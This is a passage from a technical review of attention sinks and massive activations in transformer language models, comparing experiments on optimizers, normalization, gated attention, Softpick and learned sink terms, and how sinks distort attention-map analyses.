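V-scale also changes the values themselves, which could explain the result. Another model with 0.3 billion parameters was therefore trained in which the values stayed the same and only their gradients shrank. Again, the sinks remained and the massive activations became much smaller.

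This is good evidence that gradients passing through the values help produce massive activations. It is less clear that their concentration at the sink is responsible, because V-scale weakens the gradient of every short value. Weakening gradients by the same amount at other tokens would help settle this. Chen and colleagues tested only LLaMA-like models, and they do not rule out contributions from the data, the optimizer or numerical precision.

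McClendon and colleagues checked the formula in a model with 51 million parameters by removing one large channel at a time. As predicted, the gradient multiplied by rms(*h*) stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest activation changed rms(*h*) by only about 5%. The gradient shrinks as the whole vector gets longer, so this account does not explain why a few channels become so much larger than the rest.

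The formula also sets no upper limit on the length. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, limits the growth of massive activations. Their peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay about halves the peak. Without weight decay, their size did not peak during the observed part of training.

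Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, where larger activations did not produce more sinks. Turning off weight decay raised the model's largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but its sink ratio fell from 46% to 34% and its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4.

### Why the large values are in a few channels

Chance largely determines which channels become massive. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed in random seed, and no channel was among the top three in more than one version. But chance doesn't explain why a few channels stand out at all, since the architecture treats every direction alike.

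In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues attribute this to Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and uses both to set the step size. Because it does this separately for each weight, it treats individual channels differently from other directions in the vector space.

They tested this by training a small GPT-2 with different optimizers. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for values that follow a bell curve and much higher when a few values are extreme. All the models in the table used Miller's softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator, and an RMSNorm with a single gain for all channels. The models that used plain gradient descent (SGD) were trained eight times as long as the others.

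| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam, their own method, rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated space, and rotates the step back, so Adam no longer favors the model's own channels. A rotation can spread a large value across many channels without changing the vector's length. For example, it can turn a vector with 3,000 in one of 4,096 channels and zero in the others into one with about 47 in every channel.

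Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate remedies, but their main results only partly support this. The next table shows results for a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained for longer. "Heads favoring the first token" is the share of all head-query pairs in which the first token received the most attention.

| Training | Heads favoring the first token | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens |
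|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 53% | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Adam, Miller's softmax | 2% | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 42% | 4,285 | 433 |
| OrthoAdam, Miller's softmax | 2% | 318 | 262 |

At ordinary tokens, the largest values depend mostly on the optimizer. At the first token, changing the softmax reduced the largest value by 84%, compared with only 39% for changing the optimizer. In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect on either. The extreme values at the first token therefore seem to require both a sink and an optimizer that favors individual channels.

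This fits the gradient account, which explains why the first token's vector becomes long but not why a few channels hold most of that length. OrthoAdam may therefore remove massive activations without making vectors short. In a GPT-2 with 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam and Miller's softmax together lowered the kurtosis to 3.1, but the largest activation at the first token was still 388. If the values follow a bell curve, typical ones are around 100, so the vector is still long.

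*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also distinguishes outliers at the first token from those in whole channels. GPT-OSS, which has a learned term that absorbs spare attention, has neither sinks at real tokens nor massive activations, but some of its channels still have large values throughout a text.

Adam also helps keep the large channels from shrinking. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients on the weights that write to these channels were too weak to offset weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough.

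But changing the optimizer does not always remove outliers. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, replacing Adam with Muon, an optimizer that does not favor individual channels, left considerable outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Combining Muon with two other changes removed them.

### Models with one pattern but not the other

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues directly tested whether sinks can exist without massive activations. They trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The table shows the results of changing the normalization.

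| Normalization | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich norm | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich norm, query-key variant | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

Sandwich norm normalizes a block's output as well as its input. With 4,096 channels and no learned gain, a block could then add at most 64 to any channel, so building up a value in the thousands would take many blocks. In the query-key variant, only the queries and keys receive normalized input. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that limits each channel separately, so a large value in one channel no longer shrinks the others.

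The results show that a model can have many sinks without activations in the thousands and still predict text equally well. Peng and colleagues report strong sinks at tokens whose vectors are much shorter than usual. The conference version of Sun and colleagues' paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, therefore calls the co-occurrence "largely an architectural artifact of modern Transformer design", meaning that a change of architecture removes it.

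Massive activations did not clearly disappear in all three models. Values of 520 and 153 still exceed 100, one of the two usual thresholds, and whether they pass the other depends on the median activation. Only the query-key variant is clearly below both. Sun and colleagues also do not identify how the first token stands out in these models, saying only that the models use "alternative strategies".

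They take the low value of 92 in the query-key variant as evidence that massive activations mainly serve the queries and keys. The gradient account could also explain it. In this variant the value matrix reads the unnormalized stream, so increasing a vector's norm no longer weakens the largest gradients, which pass through the values. Training would then be less likely to produce massive activations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

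Other changes affected the two patterns differently:

- **Feed-forward block.** An older design with the GeLU function raised the sink ratio from 46% to 69%, while the largest activation fell slightly, to 3,369. The earlier models with linear blocks or attention alone also had more sinks, but far smaller activations.
- **Amount of training.** Doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio to 63% and halved the largest activation, to 1,848.
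- **Learning rate.** A quarter of the usual rate lowered the sink ratio to 19% and the largest activation to 1,447. Perplexity rose to 11.8.
- **Head dimension.** Shrinking all 32 heads from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4% and the largest activation to 291. Perplexity rose to 11.3.

The changes to the learning rate and head dimension reduced both patterns but also made the models worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio partly reflects how well training went. Their earlier comparison is more convincing evidence for the effect of head dimension because it kept the total number of dimensions the same.

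Massive activations can also exist with few sinks, as in the models that Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts. This can still be consistent with the gradient account, which ties massive activations to sinks, because the concentration of gradients depends on the total attention a token receives, whereas the sink ratio counts heads above a threshold. If 4,000 tokens each put 10% of their attention on the first token, that token receives a total of 400, although the head doesn't count as a sink head.

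Networks without attention are a clearer counterexample, since they can't have attention sinks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in feed-forward networks with residual connections and in ResNets, which process images with local filters. Sinks therefore can't be the only cause of massive activations, although those in these networks may have a different origin from those in language models. In ResNet18, they build up gradually instead of appearing at one layer.

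Residual connections seem to matter more for keeping massive activations than for creating them. When the same study removed the connections, large values still appeared in early layers but mostly did not persist.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves both as working memory and as the source of the final prediction. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate stream for each purpose. Massive activations still formed at the first token, in the stream that produces the prediction. Vemula takes this as a sign that they have a function. The result shows that training favors them in this design too, but not that they are necessary in every model, since models with other kinds of normalization perform as well with much smaller activations.

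### Do they work together to limit mixing?

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the over-mixing view to both patterns. It proposes that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens and that massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the others.

The division of labor makes sense if we consider a head that puts 95% of its attention on the sink. That leaves only 5% for mixing ordinary tokens with each other, but every token also receives 95% of the sink's value vector. If that vector were long, it would make the tokens more alike. Massive activations could keep it short, because they dominate the sink token's normalized vector and, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found, value matrices respond only weakly to the massive channels.

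The main experiment supports this idea. Removing the sink token's value vector brought sinks back in models without massive activations. A value vector has no direct effect on attention weights in its own layer, so removing it must work indirectly, perhaps by keeping the sink token's content out of the vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented massive activations in the trained LLaMA3-8B model, the sinks disappeared. The BOS token may have lost its constant key and gained a longer value vector, and either change could have removed the sinks. Repeating the experiment with the BOS value fixed at zero would show how much of the sink depends on the key.

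According to the theory, gates and added normalization layers can replace massive activations while leaving most sinks in place. The sandwich-norm results are consistent with this. The gating results are harder to reconcile with it, because Sun and colleagues found that per-head or per-channel gates removed most sinks as well.

The theory also has to explain how the sandwich-norm and DynamicTanh models keep the sink token from mixing with the others. They may have learned value matrices that give the sink token a short value vector without massive activations. Measuring the length of that vector would test this. If the vector is long and the models still predict text well, limiting this mixing can't be as important as the theory suggests.

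## Can sinks be removed without loss?

Several changes to the architecture remove the sink at the first token, and most of the resulting models predict text about as well as ordinary ones. The sink is an artifact in the sense that changing the architecture can remove it, but it can still have a function in an ordinary model.

Removing the sink token also may not remove its function. If sinks keep the output of attention heads small, a model can stop using the first token and keep those outputs just as small by other means.

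### Learned keys and values

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and split the attention output into the part from the two sink tokens, which had massive activations, and the part from all other tokens. The sink tokens' part was almost identical at every position, and it was similar for other texts.

A contribution that barely depends on the text could be a parameter of the model instead. They therefore gave each head a learned key *k*′ and a learned value *v*′ that belong to no token. The head's result for a query *q* becomes

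*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ + *w*′*v*′

where *w*′ is the softmax weight of the extra score *q* · *k*′ / √*dₖ*, and all *n* + 1 weights sum to one.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three versions of GPT-2: an ordinary one, one with an extra learned token at the start of each text, and one with extra learned keys and values in its attention heads. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. A likely reason is that an extra token still passes through every layer, so later heads can attend to it selectively only if its vector stands out in the residual stream, whereas a learned key is directly available to its head. The experiment used only a small GPT-2 and did not examine training stability.

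Gu and colleagues also moved the sink to a learned key. When they removed the learned keys from the trained models, the first token did not become a sink again and performance dropped significantly. The models had come to depend on the learned key as ordinary models depend on the first token.

Registers in image models may work in the same way. In four DINOv2 models with registers, Sun and colleagues replaced every register's vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Fixed values therefore worked about as well as the original registers for this task, which counts against the view that the model retrieves information about the image from them.

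### An extra term in the denominator

Miller's correction to softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator, is a simpler version of the same idea. But the fixed 1 becomes less effective as texts get longer. If every token scores −10, 100 tokens together get about 0.5% of the weight, and 100,000 tokens get 82%.

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models have a learned number *b* for each head instead:

weight *wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / (exp(*b*) + exp(*s₁*) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

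With *b* = 5, the same 100,000 tokens get only 3%. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the calculation as an ordinary softmax over the token scores and *b*. The model then discards *b*'s share and leaves the other weights unchanged. Unlike in ordinary softmax, lowering every token's score by the same amount therefore reduces the total attention to tokens.

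Every second attention layer in GPT-OSS attends only to the most recent 128 tokens. The first token soon falls out of range, so a built-in alternative to using it as a sink is especially useful in those layers.

The table compares the designs as if each added one entry to the list of tokens.

| Design | Score of the extra entry | Value of the extra entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Depends on the query | Learned |
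| Gu and colleagues | Depends on the query | Zero |
| Miller | Zero | Zero |
| GPT-OSS | Learned number | Zero |

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) criticizes the last two designs because their extra term does not depend on the input, which limits how well a head can adapt its output to the context. A head can still vary the total weight on real tokens, but only by changing their scores.

Researchers disagree about whether GPT-OSS still has sinks at real tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports none, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found BOS sinks in the smaller model, particularly in the middle layers. Part of the disagreement may arise because *A Unified View* averages its attention maps over all layers, which would make a sink that is strong in only some layers look weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues look at each layer separately and see the sink strengthen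 and weaken from one layer to the next. They think this happens because BOS is out of range in the layers with short windows.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the BOS sink survives because GPT-OSS has no learned value, so the model still needs a real token to add a constant vector. Experiments by Gu and colleagues count against this, since an extra key with a value of zero was enough to remove the first token's sink. But those models had only about 60 million parameters, and the score of their extra key could vary with the query.

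### Gating the output of attention

A gate reduces a head's output directly, after the softmax. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants of gated attention. In the best one, the head first computes its usual weighted sum *y* for the current token. The model then multiplies each channel of *y* by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = *y* × σ(*Wx*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

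Here *x* is the current token's normalized vector, and *W* is a learned matrix. If a head's output wouldn't be useful, the gate can bring it close to zero regardless of how the attention weights are distributed.

The main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters (about 2.5 billion active per token) trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, "largest activation" is each layer's maximum, averaged over all layers.

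| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the head's output, one per channel | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the head's output, one per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
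| On the head's output, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the head's output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The best gate nearly eliminated both patterns and raised accuracy from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9% to 55.3% on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. One gate per head added just 1.6 million parameters and worked almost as well.

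The improvement does not show that sinks were harming the ordinary model, because the gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 gave nearly half of the improvement in perplexity while leaving the sink almost unchanged. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, a head's value and output matrices follow each other directly, so they act as a single linear map. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions. Normalizing each head's output also makes the computation non-linear, and it lowered perplexity to 5.85 with almost no extra parameters.

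The gate on the values cut the largest activation by 88%, but the first token still received 30% of the attention, so a sink can persist even when massive activations are largely removed. This gate depends on the token that supplies the value, so it can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for another. The head still needs a sink for that. But the gate can shrink the sink token's value, which may explain the smaller activations. The V-scale change that Chen and colleagues tested had much the same effect.

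Gates also made training more stable. Doubling the learning rate of a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters raised its perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. The gain at normal learning rates was smaller. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, a 28-layer model of the same size reached a perplexity of 6.13 with gates and 6.18 without them.

### Which gates replace a sink

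In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues tested what information a gate needs to reduce sinks. Gates computed from the current token's vector lowered the sink ratio of their standard model from 46% to 4.5% with one gate per channel and to 6.4% with one per head. The ratio stayed between 41% and 44% with gates whose learned settings were fixed, and was 41% with a gate that depended only on position.

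Two gates gave intermediate results. A single gate for all heads, computed from the current vector, gave a ratio of 31.2%. This agrees with what Qiu and colleagues found for a shared gate, and makes sense if different heads need to contribute little at different tokens. A gate computed from the token's starting vector, before any attention, gave 31.1%. The word at a position apparently helps somewhat to determine whether a head is needed there, but the context matters more.

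Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned substitute for a gate that responds to the input. Perplexity was between 10.0 and 10.2 with every gate they tested and 10.1 without one, so they did not see the clear improvement that Qiu and colleagues reported. Both studies still support the claim that removing sinks with a gate does no harm.

The gated models no longer have a sink token, but the gates serve the same function of letting a head add little to the output. In the best model from Qiu and colleagues, the average gate value was 0.12, so the gates removed most of what the heads would otherwise have added. We would expect this if the heads still add little much of the time and the gates are a more direct way to achieve that.

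A stronger test would remove the sinks' function as well as the sinks themselves. The models that Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts come closest to this, but we would have to measure how much each head adds to the residual stream to find out whether they have also lost the function.

### How gates change the gradients

A gate also weakens the gradients that sinks concentrate, and these gradients may be what produces massive activations. Kim and colleagues show that it reduces the contribution of each token that attends to the sink. If *Gₜ* is the gate at token *t* and *gₜ* is the gradient at the gated output, the gradient at the value of token *s* is

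*A*(*s*, *s*)*G*ₛ*g*ₛ + *A*(*s*+1, *s*)*G*ₛ₊₁*g*ₛ₊₁ + … + *A*(*T*, *s*)*G*_T*g*_T

In the earlier example with 1,000 identical gradients, setting every gate to 0.1 would reduce the total from 900 to 90 times a single gradient, without changing the attention weights.

They trained a model with the architecture of Pythia-410M with and without such a gate.

| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
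| Average attention to the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| First token's value gradient, relative to the average of other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67 |

This comparison can't separate the gate's direct effect on gradients from the effect of weaker sinks, because both would lower the values in the second row. So they also set all the gates to 1 in a gated model with about 1 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The first token's relative gradient rose, which shows that the gates had been reducing it directly.

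A gate also weakens the gradients at other values, so it lowers the first token's share only if it tends to be nearly closed at the tokens that attend most to the first token. We would expect this if the head has nothing to add at those tokens. The results fit the account by Chen and colleagues but don't prove it, because gates change several things at once.

### Softpick and the cost of exact zeros

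Softpick is a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, the formula is

weight *wᵢ* = max(exp(*sᵢ*) − 1, 0) / (|exp(*s₁*) − 1| + … + |exp(*sₙ*) − 1|)

Softpick, a replacement for softmax in attention, gives no weight to tokens with a score of zero or less, so a head outputs zero if all its scores are negative. The paper that introduced it, *Softpick* (2025), reports a sink ratio of 0% in models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, much smaller activations, and better results after quantization to low precision. Softpick was competitive with softmax in the smaller model but did worse in the larger one with the same training setup.

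One problem with Softpick is that tokens with negative scores still count in the denominator. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the irrelevant ones have a score of −5. Each irrelevant token adds almost 1 to the denominator, so the relevant one gets a weight of 60% when there are 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% when there are 10,000. Softmax would still give it 69% with 10,000. Lowering the irrelevant scores to −10 would raise the softmax weight to almost 100% but would not raise the Softpick weight. The Softpick paper calls this dilution underscoring.

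Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, tested whether the negative scores could be left out of the denominator. When they trained a model with 130 million parameters this way, its loss stayed at the level of random guessing. At the start of training, every layer had some queries for which no token had a positive score, so the denominator was zero. Other queries had a denominator so close to zero that the gradients exceeded 10¹². The negative scores therefore help keep the denominator away from zero, even though they dilute attention in long texts.

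Softpick trains normally and has trouble later, so the paper's title, which continues "Why Softpick Fails at Initialization", is misleading. The variants without the full denominator are the ones that fail at the start. Sood and colleagues tested Softpick on passkey retrieval, in which the model has to find a number hidden in a long text. At about 1,000 tokens, the Softpick model with 130 million parameters succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the one with 230 million parameters never succeeded.

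They then trained a version that uses the full denominator to compute the weights but ignores the negative scores in the denominator's gradient. This 230-million-parameter model found the number every time at about 1,000 tokens and 77.6% of the time at about 2,000. It also had slightly fewer "dead" heads, 23 of 238, compared with 29.

They consider Softpick's failure consistent with underscoring. But both versions use the same formula for the weights, so both are subject to the same dilution, and one still succeeds. The difference must come from what the models learned, although with only one training run for each version and size, it could also be chance.

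### Outliers that rescale other values

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that large values in the residual stream are useful for a similar reason. Besides massive activations, it studies channels whose values are large for most tokens, which it calls residual sinks.

The argument relies on how RMSNorm works. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, and all but one have a value of 1 or −1. If the remaining channel is 0, normalization leaves the magnitudes of the others at about 1. If it is 64, they shrink to about 0.71, and at 640 they shrink to about 0.1. The model can therefore scale the rest of the vector by changing a single value, which the paper calls outlier-driven rescaling. In models that rely on it, the learned gain for the large channels is far below average, for example 0.006 instead of 1, so these channels contribute little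 after normalization.

A sink also rescales other values through a shared denominator. Its high attention score increases the softmax denominator, which shrinks the weights of all the other tokens.

If rescaling is useful, limiting the outliers should cause harm unless something replaces them. To test this, the team trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens while capping every value in the residual stream at a fixed size.

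| Cap on activations | Without gated attention | With gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | Training failed | – |
| 10 | Training failed | 1.960 |

With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003, so most of the dependence on large values came from attention. That increase suggests the residual sinks have some use too, although a difference this small is weak evidence.

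The team then added a gate after each RMSNorm, so that the model could rescale its vectors without outliers. Together with gated attention, this GatedNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. A learned factor for each channel just before normalization reduced them to 640 and 1.954. It lets the model keep a moderate value in the residual stream and enlarge it only in the normalized copy.

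These results show that capping outliers can ruin training, but they don't show that every model needs outliers. The sandwich-norm models that Sun and colleagues trained had far smaller activations and did as well as the standard model. Sun and colleagues and the Qwen team also got different results with DynamicTanh, which removes the shared denominator. It matched the standard model in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but in the Qwen team's experiments it raised the loss by 0.259, equivalent to about 30% higher perplexity.

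The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 for all their normalization tests. The Qwen team's standard model used 0.0043, and their DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at 0.0005. Outlier-driven rescaling may therefore help most at high learning rates. This would fit the finding that gates, another way to rescale, also allow higher learning rates.

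### Long contexts

Models without sinks may adapt better to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, and the ordinary one scored 79.5. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

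Even at 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model's score fell to 37.9 after the extension, while the gated model scored 72.9. Qiu and colleagues suspect that changing the position encoding disrupts the attention scores that sinks, unlike a gate, depend on, but they have not tested this directly. The two models scored nearly the same before the extension, which suggests that sinks do little harm at lengths the model was trained on.

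Rizwan and colleagues' experiments are too small to show whether new kinds of attention "fix" sinks at a million tokens, the question in their title. Their models had about 1 million parameters and processed at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but three runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the researchers rightly call the result inconclusive.

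The gates in these small models averaged 0.69, so they were mostly open, while those in the much larger model from Qiu and colleagues averaged 0.12. The small models were trained for only 1,500 steps and apparently never learned to close their gates. A gate lets a model do without a sink, but the model still has to learn to use the gate.

A change in the training objective had a much larger effect. When Rizwan and colleagues computed the loss only at the answer to a retrieval question, instead of at every position, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. Accuracy stayed about the same (33.3% vs. 32.0%). This fits the no-op argument, because heads no longer had to avoid adding noise at positions whose predictions did not count. But a model could score 25% by guessing among the four values in the text, so neither version had learned the task well.

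### Gates and learned sinks in open-weight models

Among leading open-weight models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a learned term like the one in GPT-OSS, according to Su and colleagues, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention. In *A Unified View*, the Qwen team reports that Qwen3-Next has weaker sinks than the other models the team examined, and that its largest activation is 38.5. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has no such gate, has activations above 1,000 at the first token. The two models also differ in other ways, including Qwen3-Next's use of linear attention in most layers. One channel in Qwen3-Next is still unusually large at most tokens, so the gate has not removed every kind of outlier.

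According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, and the other 24 use full attention with a gate. The model accepts up to a million tokens.

Kimi K3 combines earlier outputs with a learned weighting, called attention residuals, instead of a plain sum. This could counteract the gates, because the weights come from a softmax, which adds a second place in the model where weights must sum to one. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) compared LLaMA-3.2-1B with and without attention residuals, and found stronger sinks and larger outliers with them. In the tiny hybrid models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, attention residuals instead reduced the largest activation by 60% and left the sink about the same. Neither experiment tested a large model that, like Kimi K3, has a gate on every full-attention layer.

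Rizwan and colleagues plan to measure Kimi K3 at seven context lengths between 4,000 and 1 million tokens. They decided in advance to count the sink as fixed only if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention in the 24 full-attention layers at every length.

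## How sinks and outliers distort attention maps and similarity scores

Researchers often use attention weights to judge which tokens and heads matter in a model, and cosine similarity to judge which inputs the model represents similarly. Both measures can be misleading, attention weights because of sinks and cosine similarity because of a few very large values.

### A large weight can mean a small contribution

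An attention map leaves out the value vectors, so a head that puts 90% of its weight on BOS seems to rely on BOS even if BOS adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted value. Let *wⱼ* be the weight of token *j*, and *f*(*xⱼ*) its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix, which can stretch or shrink it. The contribution is

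‖*wⱼ f*(*xⱼ*)‖ = *wⱼ* × ‖*f*(*xⱼ*)‖

Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on BOS, 5% on a noun, and 5% on tokens with values close to zero. If *f*(*x*) has length 0.1 for BOS and 3 for the noun, BOS contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the noun contributes 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. BOS looks 18 times as important as the noun in the attention map, but it contributes 60% as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia texts from Clark and colleagues' study. The separators received large weights but contributed little. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that attention to separators is a no-op, and helps explain why small changes to those weights hardly affected BERT's loss.

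The measure also showed that more frequent words tended to have shorter transformed values (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), whereas attention weight had almost no relation to frequency. BERT therefore gives common words less influence in a way that an attention map can't show.

Translation offers an independent check, because reference data show which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models and matched each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an established alignment program.

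Sinks can also distort statistics averaged over many sentences. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) studied NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. When it translated English into four African languages, content tokens received 9% to 17% of the attention to the source sentence. Most of the rest went to the end-of-sentence token.

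Mutisya and Mugane compared how evenly a model spread its attention when it continued its own translation and when it was given the correct preceding words. The difference was 8.0 percentage points. It rose to 16.9 after they removed punctuation and special tokens from the attention maps and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one.

However, rescaling discards the total weight on content tokens. A head that puts 2% of its weight on them then counts as much as one that puts 60%, even if the first adds almost nothing. Measuring contributions avoids this because it preserves their size.

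### Contributions also have a direction

Two long contributions can cancel each other if they point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account by comparing each contribution with the head's output *o*:

*cⱼ* = *wⱼ* × (‖*f*(*xⱼ*)‖ / ‖*o*‖) × cos(*f*(*xⱼ*), *o*)

These contribution weights sum to one but can be negative. In the example above, suppose the value of BOS points exactly opposite to the noun's. The output then has length 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06. The noun's contribution weight is 0.15 / 0.06 = 2.5, and that of BOS is −1.5. The negative sign means that BOS canceled part of the noun's contribution.

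To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four language models and zeroed the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. Contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens mattered, and raw attention weights were the worst. Including direction improved the ranking more than including length did. The main tests left out sink tokens, so they mostly show that the measure works for ordinary tokens.

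A separate analysis of LLaMA-3.1-8B shows that attention weights are an especially poor guide to how much a sink contributes. Attention weights explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights for later tokens, but only 8% for the first token.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the length-based measure to the whole attention block. This matters because the residual stream also carries a token's own vector through the block, and that vector can be much larger than anything the heads add.

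Measuring value vectors can also show what a sink does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found sinks in the largest DINOv2 whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, mostly in early and middle layers. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. In pretrained image models, setting the short value vectors to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, but replacing them with ordinary ones changed the patch vectors more. Zeroing the longer value vectors had a clear effect.

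### Heads that look inactive

A head that attends mostly to a sink looks inactive, but it may be useful on other texts. For example, Guo and colleagues found a head in LLaMA2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, treat a head as inactive on a given input if zeroing its output does little harm. They tried to find such heads with six measures:

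- the average attention weight on the first token
- how concentrated the attention is
- the length of the first token's value
- the average length of all the values
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

They used each measure both as it is and relative to its average across the heads in the same layer, which gave 12 scores. For each question in MMLU, they zeroed the heads that a score identified as inactive. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

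| Model | Using first-token weight | Using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

In 8 of the 14 models, the best score was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer. This makes sense because the output is what the head adds. First-token weight did especially badly in the OLMo-2 models, which often also use a second token as a sink.

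First-token weight was also less consistent across datasets than relative output length. To identify 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive by first-token weight, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. These heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. With relative output length, the threshold was between 0.43 and 0.48 on all three datasets, and the heads were distributed similarly over the layers on each.

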